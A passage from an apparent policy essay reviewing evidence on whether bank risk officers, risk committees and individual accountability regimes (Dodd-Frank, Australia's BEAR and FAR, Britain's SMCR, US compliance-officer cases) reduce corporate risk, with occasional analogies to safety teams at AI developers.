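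A one-point increase in the index was associated with a reduction of 0.029 in tail risk (standard error 0.010) and 0.019 in the bad-loan ratio (standard error 0.008). Before the crisis, Wells Fargo scored 1.272 and Citigroup 0.482, a gap of 0.79. If two otherwise similar banks differed by that much, the estimates imply that the higher-scoring bank would lose about 2.3 percentage points less on an average bad day, and its bad loans would be lower by about 1.5% of assets. The estimates are imprecise, especially for bad loans, where the data are compatible with a coefficient anywhere from about 0.003 to 0.035.

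The index doesn't include the risk officer's reporting line, so these results are weaker evidence about reporting lines than they seem. An alternative version of the index adds a related feature, whether the managers' main risk committee reports to the board instead of the chief executive, and it gave similar results. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board committee, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with the committee's quality, while the officer's pay was associated mainly with higher profits. A well-paid risk officer may therefore matter less than directors who understand banking and meet often.

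One result also weakens the obvious explanation, that strong risk officers kept their banks out of risky mortgage securities. Banks with high scores held fewer of these securities in a simple comparison, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli adjusted for the disproportionately large holdings of the biggest banks.

### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

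In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance During the Financial Crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2010) studied whom a bank's risk officer reports to. They expected an officer who reports to the chief executive to have less influence, because chief executives gain pay and prestige from growth, and their share options can become more valuable when the bank takes more risk.

The study began with 372 American banks but had information on reporting lines for only 85, mostly larger ones. In 2006 the chief risk officer reported to the board at seven of these banks and to the chief executive at six. The other 72 had a different arrangement, had no chief risk officer, or did not disclose a reporting line to either.

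From July 2007 to December 2008, the average share price of the 85 banks fell by 26%. After adjusting for other differences, Aebi and colleagues found that returns were 24 to 39 percentage points higher where the risk officer reported to the board than at the 72 other banks. Where the officer reported to the chief executive, they were 28 to 37 points lower. Profits followed the same pattern. When Aebi and colleagues published the study in 2012, they reported the same main finding for share returns and return on equity.

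The effects are too large to take at face value. Together they imply a gap of 53 to 74 percentage points between banks that differ in one reporting line. There are seven banks in one group and six in the other, so a couple of unusual banks could produce much of the gap. The most detailed version of the analysis uses 26 explanatory variables for 54 banks, which leaves little information for estimating each effect.

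Other results from the same study suggest that formal rank did little. Putting the risk officer on the bank's executive board made no detectable difference. Having a risk committee brought no benefit in itself, though banks whose committees met more often did better. This agrees with Ellul and Yerramilli's finding on board committees, and is a reason to ask not only whether a body such as OpenAI's safety committee exists but also how often it meets. The two studies differ on financial expertise. Ellul and Yerramilli count a risk committee member's experience in finance as a strength, while Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more former and current financiers on the whole board tended to do worse.

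Share returns are also an imperfect measure of a risk officer's work. Aebi and colleagues point out that a strong officer may lower returns in good years by turning down profitable risks. A comparison that covers only a crash will make caution look better than it would over a full cycle.

### When a senior officer goes with more bribery

Outside banking, companies with more senior compliance officers can have worse results. In *To control or to compromise?*, Liu, Xu and Liu (2021) found that the higher a chief compliance officer's rank, the more likely the company was to have violated the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act. Companies with senior compliance officers also paid their auditors more, even when they had no violation.

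Liu and colleagues think promotion can compromise the officer and make a company's compliance policies more aggressive, and that auditors charge more because they recognise the risk. Executives might, for instance, promote someone who helps them find ways to close deals, and an officer who has joined the leadership has more to lose by objecting.

Trouble may also lead a company to promote its compliance officer. A company might discover bribes in its foreign offices, appoint a senior compliance officer to clean up, and settle with prosecutors several years later. A researcher would then see a senior officer at a company with a violation, even though the bribes came before the appointment. This does happen in some form. One general counsel told The Practice that several of the first companies to create separate compliance departments did so while resolving a major scandal. *Should Compliance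 Report to the General Counsel?* (2013), a survey report by the compliance associations SCCE and HCCA, mentions several settlements that required compliance to report to the company's leaders. Higher audit fees also fit this explanation, since auditors have reason to check a company more carefully after a scandal.

Better detection could produce the same pattern. Researchers can count only the bribes that come to light, and a senior officer with staff and access may find more of them and persuade the company to report them. A company with a weak officer could then have more bribery but fewer known violations. Better detection explains the higher audit fees less well, unless the officer's findings also create more work for the auditors.

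Promotion after trouble is probably the best supported of these explanations, because there are documented cases of it. Compromise is harder to establish, since it depends on what the officers did after their promotion. The dates of the bribes would help to distinguish the three explanations. If the bribes mostly came before the promotion, compromise can't explain them. If they came afterwards, we would then need to know whether the company or an outsider discovered them.

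Detection also helps explain why the banking studies point the other way. A bank's bad loans eventually show up in its accounts whether or not the risk officer looks for them, but a bribe may stay hidden for ever. Dangerous behaviour in AI models is more like bribery in this respect. A safety team with more authority may report more problems simply because it can run more tests, so a rising count would be weak evidence that it was failing.

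### Cautious banks choose strong officers

The banking results have their own problem because banks choose their risk officers. A cautious board may both hire a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans, and its bank would then have done well in the crisis even with a weak officer. A chief executive who lets the risk officer report directly to the board is probably more cautious than most to begin with.

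Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence for this in banks that had high tail risk in 1998, when a financial crisis in Russia caused heavy losses. If banks treated risk management as a tool, the ones that suffered most should have strengthened it most. They did not, and over the next decade their index scores averaged 0.075 lower than those of comparable banks. This suggests that some banks have a lasting taste for risk and dislike of strong risk officers.

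A simple comparison can also understate what strong officers achieve if risky banks are more likely to hire them. Banks with less capital, more derivatives trading and chief executives whose pay rewarded volatility tended to have higher index scores, perhaps because they had more risk to manage.

One remedy is to compare each bank with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference in culture. Using data from 1995 to 2010, Ellul and Yerramilli found that when a bank's index rose by one point, its tail risk the following year was 0.022 lower (standard error 0.010). This is better evidence than a comparison between banks, but it cannot rule out a change in the bank's attitude to risk. A new chief executive might promote the risk officer and sell the riskiest assets in the same year, and the drop in risk from the sale would look like an effect of the promotion.

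Ellul and Yerramilli therefore looked for a source of change outside the bank. They predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000, then tested whether banks with higher predicted scores had lower tail risk. They did, with a coefficient of −0.049 in the crisis years, but the standard error was 0.027, so the result is only weakly significant. The method also assumes that whatever led the other banks to strengthen their risk functions affected this bank's later risks only through its own risk function. That is debatable, because a 1999 law lifted some restrictions on what banks could do, and banks of similar size may have responded by entering similar new businesses as well as building similar risk departments.

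Ellul and Yerramilli think that strong risk functions restrain banks, but also that changing attitudes to risk affect both the strength of the risk function and how much risk a bank takes. They concede that these two explanations are very difficult to separate. Aebi and colleagues observed each bank's reporting line only once, so their study has no comparable safeguard. A more convincing test would need banks that had no choice about their risk function, such as those required by a new law to appoint a risk officer.

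## Can a law create an influential officer by requiring one?

The banks in those studies decided for themselves how much power to give their risk officers. In July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law to come out of the financial crisis, took away part of that choice. It required publicly traded bank holding companies with at least $10 billion of assets to have a risk committee on the board. When the Federal Reserve completed its rules under the Act in 2014, it also required those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer.

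The rules required the committee to be separate from the board's other committees, have an independent chair and meet at least once a quarter. All its members had to understand risk management, and at least one had to be an expert. The officer needed experience in evaluating risk and had to report directly to both the chief executive and the committee. If formal design is enough to give an officer influence, the banks that had to create these posts should have become safer.

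### Banks that had no choice

In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. They treated the law as a natural experiment, in which an outside event sorts companies into groups much as a researcher would in a trial.

Their main method, difference-in-differences, compares how much two groups changed over the same period. They could use it because many large banks already had risk committees or chief risk officers before the law required them. Fifth Third Bancorp in Cincinnati, for example, has had a risk and compliance committee under that name since 2003, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer*. Of the 52 banks that had over $10 billion both when the law passed and in mid-2014, 38 already had a risk committee and 14 had to create one. Of the 23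 that had over $50 billion on both dates, 19 already had a chief risk officer and four had to appoint one.

All these banks also faced the rest of Dodd-Frank, including stress tests and limits on trading with their own money. If those rules affected both groups equally, subtracting one group's change from the other's leaves the effect of the new post. Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out the years in which a bank was still preparing to comply.

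Their main measure of risk was volatility, the standard deviation of a bank's daily share returns over a year. The more a share price changes from day to day, the riskier investors think the bank is.

| Group | Volatility before the law | Volatility after | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already had a risk committee | 2.9% | 1.6% | −1.3 |
| Had to create a risk committee | 2.6% | 1.7% | −0.9 |
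| Already had a chief risk officer | 3.2% | 1.7% | −1.5 |
| Had to appoint a chief risk officer | 2.5% | 1.3% | −1.2 |

Volatility fell in every group, but it fell less at the banks that had to create a committee or officer. The gaps of 0.4 and 0.3 percentage points are not statistically significant. After adjusting for differences such as profitability, size and capital, Balasubramanyan and colleagues still found no effect from the committee. However, adding the officer appeared to raise volatility by a statistically significant 0.4 percentage points, or 23% of the median bank's level.

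The result is fragile because it depends on four banks. Volatility had also jumped more during the crisis at the banks that already had officers, so it had further to fall there afterwards, which made the four look worse by comparison. The apparent increase disappeared when the researchers dropped 2008 and 2009 from the data.

Their other method, regression discontinuity, uses the size threshold. A bank with $9.9 billion of assets is much like one with $10.1 billion, but only the larger one had to form a committee. If committees reduce risk, risk should drop abruptly at $10 billion. Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared banks with between $3 billion and $17 billion from 2011 onwards, excluding those below the threshold that had formed a committee voluntarily. They found no significant drop. They could not run the same test for chief risk officers because only three usable banks were near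 $50 billion.

The threshold test could easily have missed a real effect. In one version, the estimated effect of a committee that met the rules was a 0.2 percentage point fall in volatility, with a margin of error of roughly 0.8 points either way. Average volatility at banks of this size was just under 2%, so the data are consistent with even a halving of volatility.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues also tried three other measures of risk. Tail risk, which they defined as Ellul and Yerramilli had, gave the same pattern as volatility. The amount of derivatives that banks held for trading showed no significant effect. (A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or a borrower's solvency.)

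The exception was expected default frequency, an estimate by the rating company Moody's of the chance that a bank will default within a year. At banks that had to create a committee meeting the rules, it fell by 0.22 percentage points relative to other banks, a large drop given the median of 0.41%. According to the study's conclusion, this effect disappears when the crisis years are excluded, but its table still shows a significant effect of −0.235 for having any committee. The threshold comparison showed no such effect, so this is only weak evidence that committees helped.

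The published version, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues' *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), also finds no evidence that either post affects risk. The researchers extended the data to 2018, added bad loans as a measure and ran 120 versions of the analysis, according to *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), their own summary for a Columbia Law School blog. Risk was significantly lower in 3% of the versions, significantly higher in 14% and not significantly different in the other 83%.

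If the posts had no effect, about 2.5% of tests would still show a significant reduction by chance at the usual threshold, so 3% is not evidence of a benefit. The 14% that show an increase are harder to dismiss as chance, but all 120 versions use the same banks, so a few unusual banks could account for many of the increases.

### Why risk fell everywhere

The largest change in the data is the general fall in volatility after the law passed, about 1.1 percentage points after adjustment. The evidence doesn't support crediting this fall to the rest of Dodd-Frank, or concluding that rules on what banks may do work better than rules on whom they must employ. The "before" period includes the worst financial crisis in decades, and without 2008 and 2009 the fall shrinks to 0.2 points. Neither expected default frequency nor derivatives trading shows a significant general fall. The law also applied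 to every bank in this comparison, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with.

For the same reason, the experiment could miss one way the law might have worked. If executives began to take existing risk officers more seriously because examiners would now ask about them, risk would fall at the 19 banks that already had an officer, and the subtraction would treat that fall as part of the general trend. The study tests whether making a bank create the post lowers its risk, not whether legal backing strengthens an officer who is already there. The second question matters more for the leading AI developers, since they already employ safety staff.

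The years after 2010 were also fairly calm for American banks, and a risk function exists largely to prevent rare disasters. The banking panic of 2023 was a harder test. In *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime*, Wishnick describes how legally required risk committees failed at two large institutions. The committee at Silicon Valley Bank tolerated breaches of important internal controls and approved transactions that left the bank more exposed to rising interest rates. The bank also had no chief risk officer for much of 2022, according to Banking Dive. At Credit Suisse, the American risk committee allowed the risk-taking that led to a $5.5 billion loss on one rich investor's family office.

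The two failures show that a committee can hold its meetings and still approve a dangerous decision. The committees may still be useful, since nobody can count the disasters that other committees prevented.

Wishnick blames this partly on the Federal Reserve's decision to regulate the committee's membership and duties without telling it to put the bank's safety ahead of shareholder value or tying the directors' pay to safety. Shareholders want more risk than is good for the public because they gain if a risky bet succeeds, while deposit insurance and emergency lending absorb part of the loss if it fails. A committee that isn't required to put safety first could have real authority and use it to approve more risk.

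### Officers with their own agenda

In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) argue that chief risk officers did something similar before the crisis. They studied the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010. Many of these banks appointed chief risk officers in the early 2000s, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies had led to stricter laws, although those laws did not require the post. Pernell says in a Newswise release that chief executives promoted their risk experts to show that they were complying and took risk seriously.

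Banks with a chief risk officer then made substantially more use of the riskiest derivatives, according to a University of Toronto summary of the research. These were options and swaps traded privately instead of on an exchange, and credit derivatives, which pay out if a borrower defaults. The banks did not make more use of futures and forwards, which are older and safer. This contrast suggests that they were not simply growing or trading more, since they would then probably have bought more of everything.

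The summary's example is JPMorgan, whose credit derivatives reportedly covered $366 million of underlying assets in 2002, the year it promoted a chief risk officer, and more than $8 billion in 2008. Both figures are probably a thousand times too small, since bank regulators put JPMorgan's credit derivatives in the trillions of dollars by 2008. The increase is more than twentyfold either way, but the whole market for credit derivatives was growing very fast in those years, so one bank's growth is weak evidence of its risk officer's effect.

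Pernell, Jung and Dobbin propose two explanations. One is that the officers arrived with their own agenda. Risk managers had gained influence during the banking troubles of the 1980s and lost it in the boom of the 1990s, when nobody worried much about insolvency. They responded by offering to raise profits, with the new aim of maximising risk-adjusted returns, meaning profit relative to the risk taken. A manager with that aim sees a bank that stays well below its risk limit as wasting capacity, and derivatives as a precise way to move closer to the limit.

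In Aghion and Tirole's terms, these officers may have had plenty of real authority. They knew more about complex products than the chief executive did and wanted profit just as much. The law's supporters had assumed that risk experts would favor taking less risk.

An earlier talk by Dobbin supports this explanation. According to UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate*, chief executives who owned a lot of the bank's shares and institutional investors with large stakes were able to restrain the officers. Both groups had a lot to lose and enough power to overrule an expert.

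### Managers who relax

The other explanation is that once a bank had appointed a chief risk officer, the managers of its trading desks assumed that somebody else was dealing with risk and policed their own trades less. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin suggest that organisations show something similar to what psychologists call moral licensing, the tendency of people who have just done something good to feel freer to do something bad.

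This can cancel out the work of a competent officer. Suppose, with invented figures, that desk managers stop 60% of dangerous trades, and the bank appoints an officer who stops half of those the managers miss. If the managers stay as careful as before, the two together stop 80%. If the managers relax and stop only 10%, the total falls to 55%, which is less than the 60% stopped without an officer. The officer helps only if the managers still stop more than 20%. At an AI company, the same thing would happen if engineers tested a model less thoroughly because they expected the safety team to catch whatever they missed.

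The relaxed-manager effect is plausible but hard to demonstrate, because holdings of derivatives would rise whether the officer recommended them, the desk managers relaxed, or both. A bank may also hire a risk officer because it already plans to expand into complex derivatives. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with more derivatives trading tended to have stronger risk functions, which is consistent with this explanation.

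Some evidence points the other way. In *Determinants and Consequences of Risk Management Committee*, Hines (2012) found that among institutions with large holdings of trading derivatives, having a chief risk officer was associated with a reduction in those holdings. Many Canadian banks appointed chief risk officers before the crisis without getting into nearly as much trouble, which Pernell calls a puzzle. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no significant increase in trading derivatives among the banks that Dodd-Frank forced to act. This last result is only a weak objection, because Pernell thinks risk officers largely turned away from risky derivatives after the crisis. If so, the same post can have opposite effects on a bank depending on what the profession believes at the time.

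### Committees that banks chose to create

Symbolic compliance is a simpler explanation for a post that changes nothing, and it can occur without a law. In *Voluntary risk management committee formation*, Hines and Peters (2015) compared financial institutions that voluntarily set up risk committees between 1994 and 2008 with institutions that never did. They found no consistent short-term improvement in risk or profitability, and concluded that the committees served mainly to make the institutions look responsible.

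The institutions that formed committees fit this reading fairly well. They tended to have more debt, international business, recent mergers, larger and more independent boards, a major accounting firm as auditor, and poorer financial reporting. Such institutions have outsiders to reassure, but they also have more risks to manage. A committee might also need more time to have an effect than the study allowed.

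Hines's earlier dissertation found some evidence that risk fell after a committee was formed, but only at institutions that had been very risky the year before. At those institutions, a committee and a chief risk officer seemed to substitute for each other in reducing bad loans, so having both was little better than having one. Perhaps a new post helps where there is an obvious problem to fix. Very risky institutions also tend to become less risky anyway, as their worst loans go bad and leave the books. A comparison group removes that effect only if it started out equally risky.

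### When an office counts as proof

A company gets more from a symbolic office if courts and regulators accept it as evidence of good behaviour. Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, explained how they come to accept it, using employment discrimination as her main example. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, and personnel managers and lawyers promoted these as the way to obey the law. Once most large employers had them, judges began to treat them as signs of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the companies a law is supposed to govern end up shaping what it means.

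She and her colleagues tested the idea on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges' deference to such structures had grown significantly. In 1998 the Supreme Court gave these structures a formal role in some harassment cases. In those cases, an employer can defend itself partly by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and an anti-harassment policy with a complaints procedure is common evidence of that care.

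An office that protects the company can weaken the officer's influence because it also lowers the expected penalty. In the invented example of the early release, the expected loss was $70 million. If having a safety team persuaded a court or regulator to be lenient and halved the 10% chance of punishment, the expected loss would fall to $50 million. The team's existence would then give the executive less reason to listen to it. But an officer who puts a warning in writing leaves a record that prosecutors can use if the executive ignores it, which can raise the chance of punishment again.

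Edelman's account ought to fit bank supervision less well than it fits the courts. Judges see a company years later through documents that lawyers have chosen, while bank examiners visit regularly and can question the risk officer. Balasubramanyan and colleagues doubted whether banks could keep powerless officers under such supervision. But their study shows that it is much easier to check that an office exists than to check how it works. From public filings, they could tell whether a bank had a separate committee with an independent chair and quarterly meetings, but not whether its members understood risk management or whether the chief risk officer actually reported to it.

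They also counted how often banks used the word "risk" in their filings to shareholders. The average rose from 170 times in 2005 to 322 in 2015, with no significant difference between the banks that had to create the posts and those that already had them. Both groups wrote more about risk, which takes little effort.

### Why strong risk functions still go with lower risk

These results seem to contradict Ellul and Yerramilli, who found that banks with higher scores on their Risk Management Index had less tail risk, but the researchers measured different things. Ellul and Yerramilli counted a chief compliance officer or chief credit officer with bank-wide duties as a risk officer. By that definition, every bank in their sample had a risk officer by 2008, and every bank also had a board committee that oversaw risk. Differences in banks' index scores during the crisis years therefore came from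 the officer's rank and pay and the committee's experience and activity. Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured whether a bank had a risk officer at all, and counted only executives with "risk" in their title.

So having a chief risk officer may do little, even though having an influential one does a lot. Some banks that had to appoint one may already have had a credit officer doing much of the work, in which case the law changed the title more than the job. The law required a reporting line and relevant experience, but it could not make the chief executive consult the officer before a deal.

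The other possibility is that cautious banks choose strong officers. If so, a mandate would fail because it would give a bank the officer without the caution. Balasubramanyan and colleagues say they cannot tell whether a bank that freely chooses a committee becomes safer. Ellul and Yerramilli's comparison of each bank with itself over time gives the first explanation some support, but it is inconclusive. I don't think the present evidence shows how much of the link comes from the officers' strength and how much from cautious banks choosing strong officers.

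A law that required banks to have strong chief risk officers would help show whether such officers restrain risk or the bank's own caution explains the difference. For example, the law could allow only the board to dismiss the officer or set the officer's pay at banks above a certain size. If strong officers restrain risk, it should fall at banks just above the threshold whose officers had been weak, but not if the bank's caution explains everything. The study would need many more than four such banks and would have to run long enough to include a crisis.

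In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for mandatory risk committees from $10 billion to $50 billion, creating a partial test of what happens when the requirement is removed. If many of the banks between those thresholds abolished their committees, that would suggest they had seen little value in them. The public record wouldn't show whether banks that kept their committees had stopped giving them time and information.

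To find out whether managers relax, researchers would need to compare how many trades desk managers refused themselves before and after the risk officer's appointment. Examiners can ask a bank for such records, but outside researchers usually have to work with share prices and annual reports.

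## Who should be personally liable, the executive or the safety officer?

Forcing banks to appoint risk officers did not measurably reduce their risk, perhaps partly because executives lost nothing personally by ignoring the officers. A law can change that by putting someone's pay or career at stake. If the liable person is the executive whose business causes the harm, she has a reason to consult the officer before she acts. Making the compliance officer liable instead gives him a reason to object more loudly, but also to protect himself with paperwork or look for a safer job. Both designs are called individual accountability, so they are easy to confuse.

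Australia and Britain have mostly targeted executives through accountability regimes, laws that make named executives personally answerable for defined parts of a business. American financial regulators have sometimes pursued compliance officers.

### Australia's accountable persons

The Banking Executive Accountability Regime (BEAR) began in July 2018 for large banks and a year later for smaller ones, after scandals over bad financial advice and fees for services that customers never received. The Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Banking Executive Accountability and Related Measures) Act 2018* (2018) requires a bank to assign every part of its business to an "accountable person", who is a director or senior executive. The Act lists jobs that somebody must hold, including finance, operations, information technology, internal audit, risk and compliance. The bank sends its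 supervisor, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), a statement of each person's responsibilities and a map of who reports to whom.

Accountable persons must act with care and integrity, deal openly with APRA, and take reasonable steps to prevent anything that would harm the bank's financial standing. Reasonable steps include having proper controls, guarding against careless delegation, and finding and fixing problems. An executive therefore doesn't break the law just because something goes wrong, but she must be able to show what she did beforehand. An obvious way to do that is to ask the risk officer and record the answer.

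The BEAR also makes the heads of risk and compliance accountable persons, so it contains some of both designs. But they are accountable for how they run their own functions, and responsibility for the lending itself falls on the head of lending.

The first penalty is lost pay. A large bank must hold back part of an executive's variable pay, such as her bonus, for four years. The minimum is 40% of her variable pay or 20% of her total pay, whichever is less, with higher percentages for the chief executive. An executive with a salary of A$1 million and a bonus of A$600,000 would wait four years for at least A$240,000 of the bonus. If she fails in her duties, the bank must cut her variable pay in proportion to the failure, to zero if necessary.

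The second penalty is disqualification. APRA can ban someone from acting as an accountable person without going to court, but it must hear their side first. Under the original regime, a large bank could be fined up to A$222 million but accountable persons faced no civil penalties, according to Clifford Chance's *Financial Accountability Regime Bill 2021 (Cth)* (2022). The bank may not insure or reimburse accountable persons for the consequences of a breach, except for legal costs.

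These penalties address a weakness in the earlier inequality, which treated the company as one person. Suppose launching a product early would add A$100,000 to this executive's bonus, and she has a 10% chance of losing the A$240,000 held back. Her expected loss is A$24,000, so she launches. If losing that pay also came with a ban that cost her A$2 million in future earnings, her expected loss would be A$224,000 and she would wait. The figures are invented, but deferred pay alone seems a fairly weak threat unless the board is likely to cancel it.

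### What bankers said had changed

Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh (2023), in *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?*, studied the regime through a survey and 41 interviews in 15 organisations. They concluded that the regime made senior executives feel more accountable and that those who felt accountable managed risk more actively and carefully.

According to Sheedy in The Risk Coalition's *Accountability and risk governance* (2020), people who expect to justify a decision look at more information, anticipate objections and think more slowly, mainly because they don't want to look foolish. Earlier research found that expecting to justify a decision can reduce overconfidence and groupthink, but only under certain conditions. If Sheedy's account is right, fear of embarrassment may influence decisions more than the money at stake.

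*Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* (Canestrari-Soh, 2021) reports that risk and compliance staff got a bigger say because senior managers consulted them more, which is the finding that matters most for a safety team. It also reports that committees had less groupthink, since members knew that individuals would answer for the result, and that directors and auditors found their jobs easier once they knew who was responsible. Few interviewees described excessive stress or trouble recruiting executives. The main complaint was the paperwork needed to prove reasonable steps.

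According to Banking Day's *Embracing the BEAR*, 65% of respondents saw an improvement in their organisation's culture. Most also found writing the statements and maps worthwhile because it exposed disagreements about who was responsible for what. They had the most difficulty assigning responsibility for technology and data to one person. An AI company would probably have the same difficulty, since one group may choose a model's training data, another may train the model, and a third may decide which customers can use it.

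This evidence rests heavily on self-reports. Slides in Macquarie University's *Risk Governance* describe the interviewees as risk, compliance and assurance executives, 18 of whom were accountable persons. So the people who reported that risk staff had gained influence were largely risk staff themselves. They are well placed to notice whether anyone consults them, but they also have an interest in a regime that makes them more important. The head of a trading desk might have described their influence differently.

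The regime's effect is also hard to separate from that of the Hayne Royal Commission, a public inquiry into misconduct in the industry. The regime arrived during the inquiry, and every bank faced both. Executives may have started listening to risk officers because they had seen other bankers humiliated on the news. Canestrari-Soh thinks the regime amplified such shocks. After a money-laundering scandal at the bank Westpac in late 2019, other banks reviewed their own controls and approved spending they might have refused before. A comparison with similar financial companies outside the regime would have helped separate the two effects. Insurers were one candidate, since they joined the regime only in 2025, and the inquiry covered them as well.

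Canestrari-Soh warned that the effect might fade as memories of the scandals did. He also noted that APRA had not yet taken any enforcement action under the regime, and mentioned concerns that its design might make enforcement difficult. Banks that embraced the regime gained more from it than those that did the minimum, which fits the earlier evidence that cautious companies benefit most from rules about caution.

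### Three bans at one bank

Australia replaced the BEAR with the broader Financial Accountability Regime (FAR). *Financial Accountability Regime* (2026), a guide from ASIC and APRA, the two regulators that run the FAR, says the regime has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension funds since March 2025. Companies must hold back at least 40% of an accountable person's variable pay for four years, unless the amount is small. Larger companies must also tell the regulators if an accountable person starts reporting to somebody else, so a bank can't quietly move its risk chief down the hierarchy.

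The government had considered fines of up to A$1.05 million for individual executives but dropped them after the banks lobbied against them. Bright Law's *Financial Accountability Regime 2023 update* (2023) confirms that the later bill left them out. MinterEllison's *FAR status update* gives three arguments against such fines: individuals already face civil penalties in some circumstances, losing deferred pay works like a fine, and further penalties might put off good candidates. The interviews offer little support for the last argument, though they took place under a regime without personal fines.

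APRA first disqualified people under the new regime in October 2025, as Regulation Tomorrow's *APRA disqualifies two directors of Xinja Bank* (2025) reported. Xinja, an online bank, had handed back its licence in 2021. In 2020 it had raised money from investors and reported it to APRA as the highest-quality capital, which absorbs losses immediately, but undisclosed side agreements with the investors meant the money did not qualify. APRA banned the former chief executive for eight years and another director for ten, and in May 2026 it banned the former chair, Lindley Edwards, for six.

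APRA (2026) found that Edwards, among other failures, had neither told the regulator about concerns that people inside Xinja had raised about the capital nor made sure that the bank had. It did not accuse her of dishonesty. A decision like this could strengthen an internal objection. A chair who knows about it has reason to ask what happened after the last warning, and if she doesn't, a risk officer can point to the decision.

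But the bans came five to six years after the conduct. Bonuses granted in 2020 would normally have become payable in 2024, before APRA banned anyone, although a bank must postpone payment further if it thinks a breach is likely. The regime also relies on the board to cut executives' pay, and at Xinja the chair was one of the people at fault. All three bans concern one failed bank, while the regime covers about 4,500 people, according to ASIC (2026). An executive at a healthy bank could reasonably conclude that she is very unlikely to be banned.

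The two regulators announced in June 2026 that they would cut the regime's paperwork and hoped to finish by the end of the year. Accountability maps would no longer cover the people who report to each accountable person. The government also proposes that companies supply maps and statements only on request. The regulators say standards will not fall. However, bankers had complained about paperwork and praised the maps in the same study, so some of the paperwork may have been useful.

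### Britain's senior managers

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) is older and has harsher penalties. It started in 2016 in response to the financial crisis, when few senior bankers faced personal penalties for their banks' failures. *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* (Hickman, 2022) describes a shift from collective to individual responsibility and clearer standards of conduct. Regulators can fine senior managers as well as ban them, and a manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can go to prison.

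UK financial regulators have rarely used these powers. In two of the best-known cases, they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower, and Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 in 2023 for not doing enough to check that an outside supplier was ready for a computer migration. The migration then locked many customers out of their accounts. Abarca's case is more like an AI release, because he was the technical executive in charge of a launch and the regulator judged the checks he made before it.

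The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, found in 2020 that most of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved behaviour. A 2019 report by the trade body UK Finance was also positive. Neither evaluation is strong evidence, because firms have reason to tell their supervisor that its rules are working.

*Accountability in UK Financial Services* (Hickman and Brener, 2024) reports more mixed evidence from interviews with industry insiders. Interviewees said that managers documented their decisions better, and some said that managers also made them more conscientiously. Others described managers who called in lawyers or avoided risks to protect themselves. Most saw little effect on recruitment, and none supported the claim that candidates for senior jobs demanded "danger money". The regime also requires employers to give references for senior staff, so that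 people with bad records can't move between firms unnoticed, but fear of lawsuits has made some references vague.

The interviewees in Hickman and Brener's journal article, *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (2025), disagreed about whether the low number of enforcement cases was a failure, since a regime that prevents misconduct would also produce few cases. Hickman and Brener report that the lack of enforcement seemed to matter mainly as a signal. Their interviewees thought that firms had made an intense effort in 2016 and that the regulators' attention had since moved elsewhere. This resembles the fading that Canestrari-Soh thought possible in Australia.

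Britain is also trimming its regime. After a review announced in 2024, the Treasury proposed in July 2025 to halve the regime's administrative burden, partly by removing from legislation the certification rules for less senior staff. Senior managers would keep their named responsibilities.

### When regulators charge the compliance officer

American law has no general equivalent of these regimes for bank executives. U.S. regulators have occasionally charged compliance officers personally, often under laws that place the duty on the company. The *Report on Chief Compliance Officer Liability in the Financial Sector* (New York City Bar Association, 2020) collects many of the cases. The association produced it with three industry groups and so argues the officers' side, but it also reports cases that count against them.

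The most prominent defendant was Thomas Haider, chief compliance officer of the money-transfer company MoneyGram. Fraudsters had used the company's outlets to take money from its customers. The US Treasury's financial crimes agency accused Haider of failing to run an effective anti-money-laundering programme and failing to report suspicious activity. It imposed a $1 million penalty on him in December 2014. He contested it, and in 2017 he settled for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at money-transfer businesses.

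Even a quarter of the original penalty is a lot for one person to pay, and the case divided the profession. The agency's acting director said the case strengthened compliance officers by showing that such behaviour was unacceptable among them. But Reuters had reported that MoneyGram's sales staff rejected the fraud department's attempts to discipline or drop the outlets responsible. If so, the man who was supposed to install the safeguards paid the penalty instead of the people who had blocked them. An officer in that position can resign, which may make the problem worse, or stay and risk being blamed for it.

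Regulators have penalized other officers for relying on colleagues. David Osunkwo, an outside consultant acting as compliance officer for two investment firms, filed a form that overstated the assets they managed by nearly $120 million. He had used an estimate from the chief investment officer. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined him $30,000 and suspended him.

Compliance officers who had objected in time often avoided charges. At the investment adviser Pennant Management, the compliance officer had warned about the risks that later caused losses and had repeatedly asked for more resources, while the firm cut $80,000 set aside for compliance hires. The SEC acted against the firm but not the officer. At the broker Cantor Fitzgerald, compliance staff had told a senior manager about a growing number of regulatory inquiries, but he kept looking for ways to expand the business they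 involved. The industry's self-regulator did not charge the compliance staff.

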